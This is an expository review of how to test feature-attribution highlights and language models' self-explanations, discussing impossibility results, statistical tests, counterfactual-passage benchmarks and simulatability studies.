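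Changing either model's output at 0 could produce any score, including 0, so a score of 0 doesn't show that the model ignores a feature. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took SHAP-style scores near zero as a sign that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the trial's survival estimate.

A test that blanks out words doesn't meet the assumption of continuity, because each word is either present or absent. Scores can still mislead in that setting. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) gives examples in which the only relevant feature has a SHAP score of 0. A small model with two yes/no features shows how this can happen.

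| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 4 |

The input is the top row, and the baseline treats all four rows as equally likely. Feature 1 is a sufficient reason on its own, because the output stays at 1 as long as feature 1 stays at 1. But learning feature 1 lowers the expected output from 1.5 to 1 when feature 2 is unknown, and raises it from 0.5 to 1 when feature 2 is known. SHAP averages these changes, −0.5 and +0.5, and gives feature 1 a score of 0. Feature 2 gets −0.5, although changing it would not change this output. A highlight that kept only the feature with the score furthest from 0 would therefore mark feature 2 instead of feature 1.

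### Worst cases and trained networks

The theorem shows that scores can't justify inferences about a model's behaviour without further assumptions about the model. It doesn't show that such inferences are usually wrong, because specificity and sensitivity depend on the least favourable model, and a developer who trains a classifier on film reviews is unlikely to end up with one that happens to defeat attribution. Further assumptions can help a great deal. If the model is linear, for example, someone who knows the input and the baseline can usually work out the slope exactly from the score.

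Bilodeau and colleagues answer the objection partly with a result about averages. They show that the score has the wrong sign for at least a quarter of models of the form axⁿ − x, where a is drawn from a bell curve centred on 0. With n = 2 and the ±0.8 baseline from before, the score at x = 1 is 0.36a − 1 and the slope is 2a − 1. Their signs differ when a is between 0.5 and 2.78, which happens 30.6% of the time. Someone who always guessed that the output was falling would be wrong 30.9% of the time, so the sign of the score is almost useless here. But a reader who knew that the model had this form could calculate a from the score's value and get the slope right every time.

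Their experiments on real data are a better answer. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets. Five were tables of data about wine, credit approval, chess, proteins and the age of abalone, and three were image collections: handwritten digits, clothing and small photographs. For 20 test inputs per dataset, they varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction and recorded the network's output. They then checked how well attribution scores predicted the results of two tasks:

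- Recourse, where the question is whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output. A rejected loan applicant might want to know this about their credit score. The rule predicts that raising the feature will help if its score is above a threshold.
- Spurious features, where the question is whether the output is unusually sensitive to a feature that should not matter, such as a watermark on an X-ray. The rule predicts sensitivity if the size of the score, ignoring its sign, is above a threshold.

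Across 40 thresholds, SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. On some tabular tasks, simpler methods did much better, including LIME and the plain gradient (the slope of the output at the input). On images, all the methods did about as well as guessing. Integrated Gradients generally did better with each feature's minimum as the baseline than with its average, but a user couldn't know this in advance.

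The experiments used ordinary trained networks, so their results are harder to dismiss than the theorem. The image experiments are less convincing than the tabular ones. They tested individual pixels, ten sampled at a time, whereas the software estimated SHAP by hiding groups of pixels. Few people would read a heat map one pixel at a time anyway. None of the datasets contained text. The experiments also tested small changes, which SHAP and Integrated Gradients were not really designed to describe. But people do use the scores to predict what would happen if a feature changed, and the experiments give good reason not to use them that way.

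### Running the model

The theorem limits what someone can infer from scores alone, but it doesn't apply to someone who can run the model. A single run at 1.1 distinguishes the rising model from the falling one.

Bilodeau and colleagues also calculate how many runs it takes to detect an effect. Suppose the output can't change faster than L per unit of a feature. If it moves by ε somewhere well inside a range of width δ, it must differ from its starting value over a stretch at least 2ε/L wide. The chance that n random runs find this stretch is

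1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

If L is 1, the range is 0.05 and the effect is 0.01, five runs are enough to detect the effect 92% of the time. If the feature has no effect, the test never gives a false positive. But the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. For ten features, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that detecting such an effect more than 90% of the time takes about 20,000 runs.

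For text, the runs can be simple. Suppose a review contains the words "horrendous" and "waste", and three possible classifiers respond to them differently. Each classifier outputs 1 for "negative" and 0 for "positive", and the baseline is blank text.

| Result | Either word is enough | It takes both words | Only "horrendous" counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP scores for "horrendous" and "waste" | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 and 0 |
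| Decision on "horrendous" alone | negative | positive | negative |
| Decision on the review without "horrendous" | negative | positive | positive |

The scores can't show whether either word alone is enough for the classifier or both are needed. Verifying the highlight "horrendous" can show this, because it means running the classifier on that word alone. The impossibility theorem is therefore not an objection to verified highlights.

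But verification can't distinguish the left-hand classifier from the right-hand one. Both output "negative" for "horrendous" alone, yet removing the word from the full review changes only the right-hand classifier's label. The verified highlight therefore doesn't show whether deleting "horrendous" would change the label. A claim about removing a word, softening it or using it in another review needs to be tested by running the classifier on that input.

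### Stating the claim first

A test can refute a highlight only after we turn it into a prediction about what the model will do in another case. For example, if the highlighted word is "horrendous", we could predict that replacing it with a neutral word will change the classifier's label to positive.

Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025), in *Explanation Beyond Intuition*, build this requirement into their definition of an explanation. An explanation pairs a hypothesis about what a part of a model does with evidence that the part does it. The hypothesis might be that one part of a medical model creates a U-shaped curve of risk by age. The evidence could be a mathematical derivation, or an experiment in which removing that part makes the curve disappear. They argue that attribution scores aren't explanations, because the scores don't include a hypothesis, but that they can be evidence for one.

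Merry and colleagues also require a hypothesis and evidence for how the parts combine. For the classifiers above, a correct account of how each responds to "horrendous" and to "waste" separately could still leave out how it responds to both together. Under their criterion, a whole model is explainable if hypotheses backed by evidence can cover every part and every combination. This is realistic for their main example, a small model of heart-disease risk, but much less so for a large language model.

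Their standard of evidence is whatever method the intended audience accepts as adequate. This lets doctors and mathematicians ask for different kinds of proof, but it is risky for highlights because an audience might accept one just because the highlighted words look sensible.

Choosing a claim after seeing the test results can also weaken the evidence for it. A pass is weaker evidence if someone searched for a highlight that would pass. Similarly, if a developer measures the effects of many words and reports the largest, part of that effect is probably luck, which statisticians call the winner's curse. The developer can avoid this by writing down the claim before running any tests, or by choosing the word using one set of reviews and measuring its effect on another.

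### Error rates for highlighted words

Burns, Thomason and Tansey (2019), in *Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing*, provide a way to control how often a method highlights features that don't matter. The null hypothesis is that the output is no more extreme than it would be with uninformative content in place of the feature. A separate model generates the replacements and tries to make them fit the context. For a phrase in a review, the test works as follows:

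1. Run the classifier on the original review and record its confidence in "negative".
2. Replace the phrase K times with random alternatives, and record the confidence each time.
3. Count the replacements for which the confidence is at least as high as the original, add 1, and divide by K + 1. The result is the p-value.

If one of 99 replacements matches the original confidence, the p-value is 2/100, or 0.02. A low p-value means that the original phrase produced unusually high confidence compared with the replacements.

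Burns and colleagues use this null because the standard one, that the output is completely independent of a word given all the other words, would be false for every word. In a neural network, nearly any change to the input alters the output at least slightly.

Testing many phrases also produces false positives. Among 100 irrelevant phrases, about five will have p-values below 0.05 by chance. Burns and colleagues therefore control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the phrases the method reports. They use the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which ranks N p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last position k at which the p-value is at most kα/N, and reports every phrase up to and including that position. The user sets α to the highest false discovery rate they will accept. For example, with α = 0.05 and five phrases whose p-values are 0.005,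 0.012, 0.021, 0.20 and 0.60, the procedure reports the first three.

The procedure's guarantee holds if the tests are independent or have certain kinds of positive dependence. Words in a sentence are rarely independent, but a stricter version works for any kind of dependence.

The test needs many runs of the classifier because, with K replacements, a p-value can't be lower than 1/(K + 1). If only one of 200 phrases matters, its p-value has to be 0.05/200 = 0.00025 or less, which takes at least 3,999 replacements. Testing all 200 phrases this way takes about 800,000 runs.

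Burns and colleagues also offer a faster test that replaces each phrase only once. If a phrase doesn't matter, replacing it should be as likely to raise the model's confidence as to lower it by the same amount, so the number of large rises is an estimate of how many large drops are due to chance. Suppose replacing each of 25 phrases causes a drop of at least 0.1, and replacing one other phrase causes a rise of at least 0.1. The test adds one to the number of rises, so the estimated false discovery rate is (1 + 1)/25 = 8%.

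Because of the added 1, a test with a 5% limit has to report at least 20 phrases or none, so it can't single out one phrase in a short review. Pooling phrases from many reviews avoids this but weakens the guarantee. For independent reviews with up to N phrases each, the guaranteed limit rises from α to Nα. With ten phrases per review, a 5% limit becomes 50%. Error rates in the paper's simulations stayed within the intended limit, so the guarantee may be overly cautious.

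One of the paper's examples is a photograph of two impala. LIME highlighted only the animal on the left, and the faster test highlighted only the one on the right. A viewer would have found both highlights equally convincing. When Burns and colleagues replaced the right-hand impala with generated background, the classifier's confidence in "impala" dropped sharply, but replacing the left-hand one made almost no difference.

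Rejecting the null supports only a limited claim. It shows that the phrase mattered in this context compared with these replacements, but not that it was sufficient or that its effect was large. If every replacement lowered the confidence from 95.0% to 94.9%, the p-value would be as low as possible even though the phrase barely affected the confidence. The effect size therefore needs to be reported along with the p-value.

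### From one review to many

A tester needs results from many inputs to support a general claim about the model. *ExSum* (Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah, 2022) shows how badly a conclusion from one explanation can generalise. It applies SHAP to a language model trained to classify the sentiment of film reviews. In one positive review, "memorable" scored 0.479 and "for" scored −0.02. A reader might conclude from these scores that the model gives a lot of weight to very positive words and ignores words like "for".

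Zhou and colleagues turn such conclusions into rules that predict a range of scores for a certain kind of word. They evaluate a rule with three measures. Coverage is the share of all words to which the rule applies. Validity is the share of those words whose scores are in the predicted range. Sharpness is high when few words in general have scores in that range, so a vague prediction has low sharpness.

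| Predicted score for words more positive than "memorable" | Coverage | Validity | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.479 to 1 | 1.6% | 3.1% | 99.8% |
| −0.01 to 1 | 1.6% | 90.4% | 28.6% |

The rule suggested by "memorable" is wrong almost every time. A rule that is right 90% of the time has to allow nearly any score that isn't clearly negative. The conclusion about unimportant words is right more often but still unreliable, since only 64% of words like "for" and "the" score between −0.05 and 0.05. In "They felt like the same movie to me", "same" scores −0.82, which a reader who had studied only strongly emotional words would not have predicted.

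The number of inputs limits how much a tester can conclude. At the 95% confidence level, a claim that holds for one randomly chosen review could still fail for up to 95% of reviews. If it holds for all of 30 randomly chosen reviews, it could fail for up to 9.5%, and if it holds for all of 300, for up to 1%. These figures apply only if the tester chose the claim before looking at the reviews. Zhou and colleagues avoid the winner's curse by using 300 sentences to write their rules and another 1,910 to evaluate them.

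However, validity compares a rule with SHAP scores, which may not reflect how the model behaves, so a rule that matches every score could still be wrong about the model. It is safer to apply the same measures to the results of running the model. For example, the claim might be that replacing a harsh adjective with a neutral one lowers the model's confidence in "negative" by at least 20 percentage points. Coverage would be the share of reviews that contain a harsh adjective, and validity would be the share of those reviews where confidence fell by at least that much. The ExSum framework allows this because it works with any numerical measure of how the model responds to part of an input.

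A good overall validity figure, like a good overall error rate for a Merlin-Arthur classifier, can hide failures concentrated in one group. If the sentiment classifier associates "Iran" with negative reviews, replacing the adjective might have little effect on most reviews of Iranian films. A tester who suspects this should measure validity separately for those reviews.

### Weight of evidence from repeated runs

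The weight of evidence is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. For the stronger test in the opening section, a pass had a likelihood ratio of 9.5, so its weight is ln 9.5, or about 2.25. A positive weight supports the claim and a negative one counts against it.

Conti, Daka and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Alignment and Stability of Feature Importance Explanations via Weight of Evidence*, apply this idea to attribution methods such as LIME, whose scores vary from run to run because they depend on random samples. The hypothesis is that a particular set of k features is relevant. They run the method many times on the same input and treat the share of runs that select exactly this set as the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence. The probability before the evidence is 1/2ᵏ, and

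weight of evidence = ln(odds after the evidence) − ln(odds before it).

With two features, the starting probability is 1/4, so the odds are 1 to 3. If 45 of 50 runs select the set, the odds become 9 to 1, and the weight is ln 27, or about 3.3. If all 50 runs select it, the weight is infinite.

Conti and colleagues tested this on a model that predicts which *Titanic* passengers survived. They hypothesised that sex and ticket class were the relevant features. With LIME, the weight was infinite for 27 of 50 passengers and positive but finite for the other 23. SHAP gave the same result on every run, so its weight was plus infinity for 23 passengers and minus infinity for 27.

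These can't be weights of evidence about the model in the usual sense, because infinite weight should mean certainty, and repeating a calculation that never varies adds no information. The share of runs that select a set measures how consistently the method selects it, not how likely the set is to be relevant. A method that always highlighted the first word of a review would give infinite weight to the claim that the first word matters. In the model with two yes/no features, SHAP would give infinite weight to the feature that makes no difference.

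The measure is more useful as a test of stability. Conti and colleagues prove that when the hypothesis is the method's own average result, the weight tends to infinity as the variation between runs shrinks. A low weight is therefore a reason not to rely on a single run of LIME. A high weight shows only that another run would probably give the same result. To learn whether that result is evidence about the model, the user would need to know how often the method selects a set of features when the model does not rely on them. Measuring this requires models for which the features they rely on are already known.

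### Accurate models with different attributions

Equally good models can rely on different features, so a highlight from one model doesn't show which features matter for the task. People sometimes make this still broader claim anyway. For instance, a bank might tell an applicant that income was decisive and imply that any good model would rely on it too.

Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, compared how SHAP ranked features across five kinds of model on 24 datasets. Four of the models combine many decision trees, and the fifth, logistic regression, adds up a weighted score for each feature. The study used only inputs for which all five models made the same prediction, about 68% of the total. It compared the rankings for each pair of models using rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation was below 0.5 in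 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons. It averaged 0.676 between two tree-based models and 0.415 between a tree-based model and logistic regression.

The differences affected the features people would be most likely to notice. In 76.8% of comparisons, at least one of the top three features differed. On census records used to predict income, SHAP typically ranked marital status, relationship and occupation highest for one tree-based model, and education, sex and age highest for logistic regression. Someone checking for sex discrimination could therefore reach opposite conclusions about two models that made the same predictions for the same people.

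Some of the study's claims are stronger than its evidence supports. The models were not equally accurate, with averages ranging from 79.2% for logistic regression to 82.7% for the best tree-based model. Thackshanaramana reports that two copies of a tree-based model trained with different random seeds always had identical rankings, and concludes that random variation in training explains none of the disagreement. But that type of model makes no random choices in training with its default settings, so the two copies were probably the same model. Two neural networks of the same kind disagreed substantially in 34.4% of comparisons, so random variation clearly can matter. The gap between kinds of model was also much smaller with LIME than with SHAP, which suggests that some of it comes from the attribution method.

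Correlated features are another source of disagreement. If "horrendous" and "waste" always occur in the same reviews, chance differences in training may determine which one a classifier uses. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues that when features are correlated like this, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. It reports that retraining with a different random seed can flip a single model's ranking up to 50% of the time.

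None of this shows that the attributions are wrong. If one classifier relies on "horrendous" and another on "waste", an accurate method should highlight different words for each. Disagreement between attribution methods on a single model is more worrying, because the model hasn't changed. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Even then, two methods may both be correct and disagree because they use different baselines.

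Thackshanaramana suggests averaging the rank correlations between models for each input and reporting an explanation with confidence only if the average is above 0.7. In the study, the explanation for a fifth model agreed with those for the other four 89.2% of the time when their average was that high, and 34.1% when it was below 0.5. This is a reasonable check on claims about the task but a poor one on claims about a single model, because the model in use might be the exception. If a lender's model relies on sex, the lender can't answer a complaint by showing that four other models make the same decision without it.

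## Checking highlights of language models against known answers

To measure how often a method highlights the wrong words, researchers need cases where they already know what the model relied on. Such cases are hard to construct for language models that write their own answers, because these models can draw on their training as well as the text they are given.

### Why generated answers are harder to verify

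Verification compares the model's decision from the full text with its decision from the highlight. This is easy for a classifier, which picks from a short list of labels, but a language model can phrase the same answer in many ways. If it answers "Ankara" from the full text and "It's in Ankara, Turkey" from the highlight, a check for identical text fails even though the answer hasn't changed. Comparing only the first token (a word or part of a word) that the model generates is simpler, but it can't distinguish "New York" from "New Delhi".

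The model may also be able to answer without the passage. Suppose someone gives a model a passage about the Eiffel Tower and asks which city the tower is in. The model answers "Paris", and a highlight marks "Paris" in the passage. The highlight passes verification because the model still answers "Paris" when it receives only the question and that word. But the model would also answer "Paris" if it received only the question. The highlight would pass whether the original answer came from the passage or from memory, so passing has a likelihood ratio of 1 between the two.

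### Passages that contradict the model

Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, avoid this problem by using passages that contradict what the model learned in training. They first ask the model a question without a passage, such as where the football club Newport County has its headquarters, and it answers "Newport". They then add a false passage that places the headquarters in Ankara. If the model now answers "Ankara", it must have used the passage, and a good highlight should show this.

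They built four scenarios in this way.

| Scenario | Passages in the example | What the model's answer should reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting | The club is in Ankara | Whether it used the passage or its memory |
| Irrelevant | A wrestling company is in Santiago | Whether it used the passage or its memory |
| Double-conflicting | The club is in Ankara; the club is in Calgary | Which passage it used |
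| Mixed | A wrestling company is in Santiago; the club is in Ankara | Which passage it used |

The answer "Ankara" is strong evidence that the model used the passage, but "Newport" is weaker evidence that it used its memory, because the model could have copied that word from the question or the passage. Sun and colleagues say that they removed passages containing the model's own answer, yet the Ankara passage in their example describes the club as "based in Newport, Wales".

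The study covered five models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, from the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families. The questions came from four datasets, two with short passages and two with passages more than ten times as long. Sun and colleagues compared four ways of scoring tokens:

- Feature ablation replaces one token at a time with a meaningless filler token and measures how much the score for the model's answer drops.
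- Integrated Gradients, described in the previous section, starts from a text made up entirely of filler tokens.
- The attention method picks one attention head in the model's last layer and uses its weights as scores. An attention head is a unit that determines how much each token draws on the others, and a model has many of them in every layer.
- MechLight, their own method, also uses the weights of one attention head but searches every layer for it.

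MechLight picks the head that does most to favour the model's answer over the rival answer:

head score = (head's contribution to the answer given) − (head's contribution to the rival answer).

If a head adds 3.0 to the score for "Ankara" and 0.5 to the score for "Newport", its head score is 2.5. If this is the highest head score, MechLight highlights the tokens to which that head gives the most weight.

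### Scores for the four methods

Sun and colleagues tested whether the five highest attribution scores in the passages reveal the source of the answer by measuring how much of the uncertainty about the source these scores remove. For answers the model took from a passage, they also measured how high the answer itself ranks, by averaging 1 divided by its rank. For example, ranks of 1, 2 and 10 give (1 + 0.5 + 0.1) / 3, or about 0.53.

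| Method | Uncertainty removed, passage or memory (conflicting) | Uncertainty removed, which of two passages | Rank score of the answer (conflicting) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MechLight | 16.5% | 24.9% | 0.345 |
| Feature ablation | 19.8% | 17.9% | 0.175 |
| Integrated Gradients | about 9% | less than ablation | 0.310 |
| Attention, last layer | about 9% | less than ablation | 0.147 |

Sun and colleagues conclude that MechLight is best overall. Feature ablation removed slightly more uncertainty in the conflicting scenario, but its results varied much more between models and datasets.

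Even the best figures are modest. Suppose both sources are equally common and every highlight is equally informative. Someone could then name the right source about 73% of the time if the highlights removed 16.5% of the uncertainty, and about 67% of the time if they removed 9%. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

Integrated Gradients was poor at showing which source the model had used but second best at finding the answer within a passage. With two passages, its rank score averaged 0.436, against 0.526 for MechLight and 0.162 for attention. The paper's summary that gradient methods "provide little value for understanding context usage" is therefore too sweeping. A developer who already knows that the model copied its answer from a passage could still use Integrated Gradients to help find where the answer appears in it.

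All four methods did worse on long passages, where their highlights also depended on the order of the passages. MechLight and attention tended to favour the first passage even when the answer came from the second, while feature ablation and Integrated Gradients did the reverse. Swapping the passages didn't remove these biases. Sun and colleagues can't tell whether the biases come from the models, the methods or both.

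Sun and colleagues examined 50 failures from each dataset. In each failure, the model had copied the answer from the passage, but the answer wasn't among the highlight's top five tokens. With short passages, about a third of the highlights marked punctuation or words like "the". With long passages, they often marked a name or description near the answer. The highlights marked words in the question in about half of the failures on two datasets and about a quarter on the other two.

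Some of these cases may not be failures of the method. To take "Ankara" from a passage, a model has to connect the passage to the club in the question, so the club's name may have mattered as much as the city's. A highlight that ranks the club's name first could be accurate about the model and still get a low rank score.

### Faithful highlights that don't reveal the source

Sun's doctoral thesis, which includes this study, stresses that highlighted words can score well on faithfulness and still be poor indicators of whether a model used its context. The paper reports comprehensiveness, the loss of confidence when the highlighted words are removed, for two models on two datasets, with one passage and with two. MechLight scored lower than Integrated Gradients in seven of these eight comparisons, although it was much better at revealing the source. The gap was largest for a Pythia model reading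 two long passages (1,023 for MechLight and 1,685 for Integrated Gradients). Results for sufficiency were mixed.

The paper is less consistent about how faithfulness relates to usefulness. Sun and colleagues first call it surprising that Integrated Gradients and attention reveal so little despite their high faithfulness. Later, they suggest that faithfulness and usefulness go together, because feature ablation and MechLight did best at identifying the passage. MechLight's comprehensiveness figures fit the first remark better.

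The two kinds of score can disagree because they measure different things. Suppose a highlight marks "headquartered" in the question about Newport County. Removing that word may make the question unclear and lower the model's confidence, so the highlight would score well on comprehensiveness. But the model needs the word whether it takes the answer from the passage or from memory, so the highlight correctly identifies a word that mattered without showing where the answer came from.

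### From false passages to ordinary ones

A false passage makes it possible to tell whether an answer came from the passage or from the model's training, because the two lead to different answers. In ordinary use, they often agree. When a company connects a language model to its own documents, those documents should mostly be true, and the model may have learned many of the same facts in training.

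MechLight in its present form can't handle a passage that agrees with the model's memory. If both give "Paris", the answer and its rival are the same word, so every head contributes equally to both and scores 0, and the scores can't be used to choose a head. When the answers differ, a user still has to know the rival answer. With one passage, the user would get it by asking the model the question without the passage, but with two passages the user has to find the competing answers in the text.

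The constructed cases also don't require a highlight, because Sun and colleagues determine the source of the model's answer from the answer itself. A program with no access to the model could do the same by searching the passages for that answer. It would mark "Ankara" in the passage about the club, and its highlights would do very well in the tests. But for the Eiffel Tower question, it would mark "Paris" even if the model had not used the passage.

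Success on these cases is therefore limited evidence about ordinary passages. Failure is more informative, because if a method can't show where an answer came from when the passage and the model's memory disagree, there is little reason to trust it when they agree.

Suppose we edit an ordinary passage, for example by replacing "Paris" with "Lyon", and the model then answers "Lyon". This shows that the passage can override the model's memory, but not whether the original answer came from the passage or from memory. Either source might have been enough to produce "Paris", just as "horrendous" and "waste" can each be enough for a negative label. If each was enough, the question of which source the model used may not have a single answer.

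Sun and colleagues also limited the study to short answers that come mainly from one source. A summary might combine several passages with facts the model learned in training, and each token would have its own attribution scores. Someone would have to decide how to merge those scores into one highlight, and there would be no known answer to check it against.

### Predicting the answer to another question

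Another way to test a highlight is to check whether it helps someone predict the model's behavior. In counterfactual simulatability, a predictor sees a model's answer to one input and tries to predict its answer to an altered version, first without an explanation and then with one. The explanation's score is how much the predictions improve.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, built 1,204 pairs of questions from SQuAD 2.0, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia passages, including some that the passages don't answer. Both questions in a pair are about the same passage, so only the question changes. Three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answered both questions. The predictor was another language model, GPT-5-mini, and the study had no human participants.

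Hong and Roth produced the highlights with MExGen, a method that alters parts of the passage and estimates how much each part contributes to the answer. They put the top-ranked sentence or word into a fixed phrase, such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences". They also had a language model rewrite the highlighted material more fluently, and separately asked the answering model to explain its answer in writing. The table shows how many percentage points each explanation added to the share of exactly correct predictions.

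| Explanation of the first answer | Llama 3 | Mistral | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentence | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
| Top sentence and top word | +8.9 | +8.1 | +8.8 |
| Top word | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |
| Fluent rewriting of the highlight | +1.7 | +2.2 | +2.4 |
| Explanation written after the answer | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |
| Reasoning written before the answer | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |

Written reasoning helped most, followed by sentence highlights, while word highlights made almost no difference. Choosing the right sentence mattered, since a random sentence from the passage added only 4.5 points for Llama 3.

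However, the highlighted text itself may have helped the predictor. According to the main part of the paper, the predictor received the full original input, but the prompts in the appendix include only the questions, the first answer and the explanation. If those prompts are complete, the predictor never received the passage, and a sentence highlight supplied part of it. One example fits this reading. The passage gives 1263 as the founding date of an Office of Western Medicine, and the second question asks about an Office of Eastern Medicine, which the passage doesn't mention. Without an explanation, the predictor guessed 1890. With the model's reasoning, which included the observation that only the Western office appears in the text, it correctly predicted that the model would decline to answer.

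Two other results support the same conclusion. Adding a second and third sentence raised the average gain from 13.8 to 16.9 points. Reasoning from a different model gave the predictor between 79% and 98% of the gain it got from the target model's own reasoning. Most of the benefit therefore came from information about the passage and the task that any of the three models could have supplied. Giving the predictor the passage in both rounds would show how much of the gain remains.

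Leaked text can't explain all of these results. The combined highlight contains the same sentence as the sentence highlight, yet it helped Llama 3's predictor only about half as much. With DeepSeek-R1 as the predictor, both highlights improved the score for Llama 3 by only 3.9 points. The score evidently depends on the predictor as well as the explanation. Hong and Roth leave open how closely these predictors resemble people.

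In a separate test, they trained a small model to imitate each of the larger ones, with or without explanations added to the training data. Sentence highlights changed the small model's accuracy by between −1.0 and +0.2 points. Written reasoning raised it by 15.3 points when the model imitated Llama 3 and by 3.3 points when it imitated Mistral.

The poor result for word highlights doesn't show that they were inaccurate, because simulatability tests more than whether a highlight picks out the words that mattered for a single answer. For a question about who patented an engine in 1805, the top word was "Arthur", from the answer "Arthur Woolf". That may be the right word to highlight, but it doesn't help predict the model's answer to another question.

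### Highlights that a model reports about itself

Another way to get a highlight is to ask the language model which words mattered to its answer. Its reply looks like any other highlight, but it is the model's own report, generated the same way as the rest of its text. Checking the report requires running the model again on a changed input.

In the invented review of the film about Iran, a model might give "disappointed" as its reason for answering "negative". It could have learned to cite such words from people's explanations. Replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" and running the model again would reveal the influence of "Iran", which the stated reason left out.

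Some studies ask models for reports that are easier to check. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), models propose an edit to the text that would change their own decision. Running the model on the edited text shows whether the proposal was right. Larger models' edits changed their decisions more often and were more likely to target the evidence that people had marked. But prompts that guided the model with a rationale produced smaller edits that were closer to people's choices, and so more convincing, yet less likely to change the decision.

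A successful edit shows that the model's decision changes when those words change, but not that the model has any special knowledge of itself. Replacing "horrendous" with "wonderful" would probably change the answer of any competent sentiment classifier, so a model could propose that edit just from understanding the task. Trying the same edits on other models would help to distinguish self-knowledge from understanding of the task.

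Training can change the explanations models give. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) uses an attribution method to find the most influential word in each input, then trains models on explanations built around that word. It calls these explanations "pseudo-faithful" because nobody has truly faithful ones to train on. The trained model learns to reproduce the attribution method's choices, including its mistakes. If the method had picked "disappointed" instead of "Iran", training would make the model give the wrong reason more reliably.

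*From Plausible to Actionable* argues that models' explanations of themselves can help people act well even when the explanations' faithfulness is questionable. That may be a good reason to show them to users, but it doesn't make them evidence about how the model reached its answer.

### Training a model to predict the effect of removing text

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) use the results of actual removals as training data. They take multiple-choice questions on academic subjects and add a line such as "Hint: B", choosing the suggested option at random. They run the model with and without the hint and record whether its answer changes. They then train an explainer, another copy of the model, to predict whether removing the hint will change the answer and what the new answer will be.

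The table gives results for explaining Qwen3-8B. The middle column is an F1 score, which accounts for both missed changes and false alarms, and weights changed and unchanged answers equally.

| Explainer | Whole prediction right | Whether the answer changes (F1) | New answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 83.4% | 87.0 | 90.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 58.1% | 70.5 | 71.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 8.9% | 44.4 | 35.3% |

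Li and colleagues selected the questions so that about half of the answers would change, but without training, Qwen3-8B predicted a change only 8.6% of the time. When the hint had changed the answer, a user who asked the model about it would usually have been wrongly told that it had not.

Li and colleagues attribute the trained copy's lead over Llama to privileged access, meaning that a model can use its own internal workings to explain itself better than another model can. A simpler possible explanation for this task is that the copy shares the original model's knowledge and habits. To predict what Qwen3-8B would answer without the hint, a copy of Qwen3-8B can ignore the hint and answer the question itself, while Llama would often answer differently. The copy could therefore do better without any ability to inspect how the hint affected the original model.

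It is also a "self-explanation" only in a loose sense, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. Training changes the explainer but not the original model it was copied from. The explainer's reports describe that original model, and the explainer's own answers may have changed during training.

Neither point is a serious objection for someone who just wants to know whether the hint mattered, because Li and colleagues checked the predictions against what the original model did. Suppose the explainer is right 87% of the time both when the answer changes and when it doesn't, which would give the F1 score in the table. A report that the hint changed the answer then has a likelihood ratio of 0.87 / 0.13, or about 6.7. The report is useful evidence because of the explainer's measured error rate rather than how sensible the report sounds.

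The error rate applies only to similar cases, though. These hints all have the same form and location, and all openly recommend an answer. An explainer trained on them might learn how easily Qwen3-8B follows suggestions on different kinds of question, which wouldn't help it detect the influence of "Iran" on a film review. Before relying on its reports about reviews, a developer would need to remove words from a sample of reviews and measure how often the reports were right.

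Anyone who can run the original model can check a report about one removal with two runs, one with the text and one without. Li and colleagues recommend validating such reports with more rigorous techniques whenever the stakes are high. For long documents, where testing every sentence would take hundreds of runs, a developer could still save time by using the reports to choose which sentences to remove first. But testing only those sentences won't reveal an influential one that the explainer missed, so the sample should include some sentences chosen at random.

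## How readers interpret what is highlighted

Suppose "extraordinarily horrendous" passes verification as the highlight for a film review that a classifier labelled negative. One reader correctly concludes that those two words are enough to produce the label. Another concludes that the classifier ignored the rest of the review, which the verification did not test. A better test would not correct this mistake, because both readers saw the same highlight.

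### Naive and sophisticated readers

Part of the difference between readers is whether they consider why the selector chose what it chose. Guo and Spiess (2026), in *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, model a person who has to decide about a case but has time for only a few facts, such as a manager with a pile of job applications. An algorithm has access to all the facts, X. It uses a rule σ to pick a set I of at most k facts and shows the manager their values, X_I. The manager estimates the remaining facts and makes a decision. Guo and Spiess compare two kinds of reader:

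- A naive reader believes P(X | X_I). This reader uses the values shown but treats the choice of facts as unrelated to the case.
- A sophisticated reader believes P(X | X_I, σ(X) = I). This reader also takes into account that the rule picked these facts for this case.

Suppose an application has two features, A and B, each equally likely to be good or bad. The rule shows a bad feature if there is one, and it shows A if both features are bad or both are good.

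| A | B | What the manager sees | Naive belief that the other feature is good | Sophisticated belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | good | "A is good" | 50% | 100% |
| good | bad | "B is bad" | 50% | 100% |
| bad | good | "A is bad" | 50% | 50% |
| bad | bad | "A is bad" | 50% | 50% |

If the manager is a sophisticated reader, they infer from "A is good" that B is good too, because the rule would otherwise have shown B. A naive manager still thinks B is equally likely to be good or bad. A naive manager who hires only applicants who are probably good on both features therefore never hires anyone.

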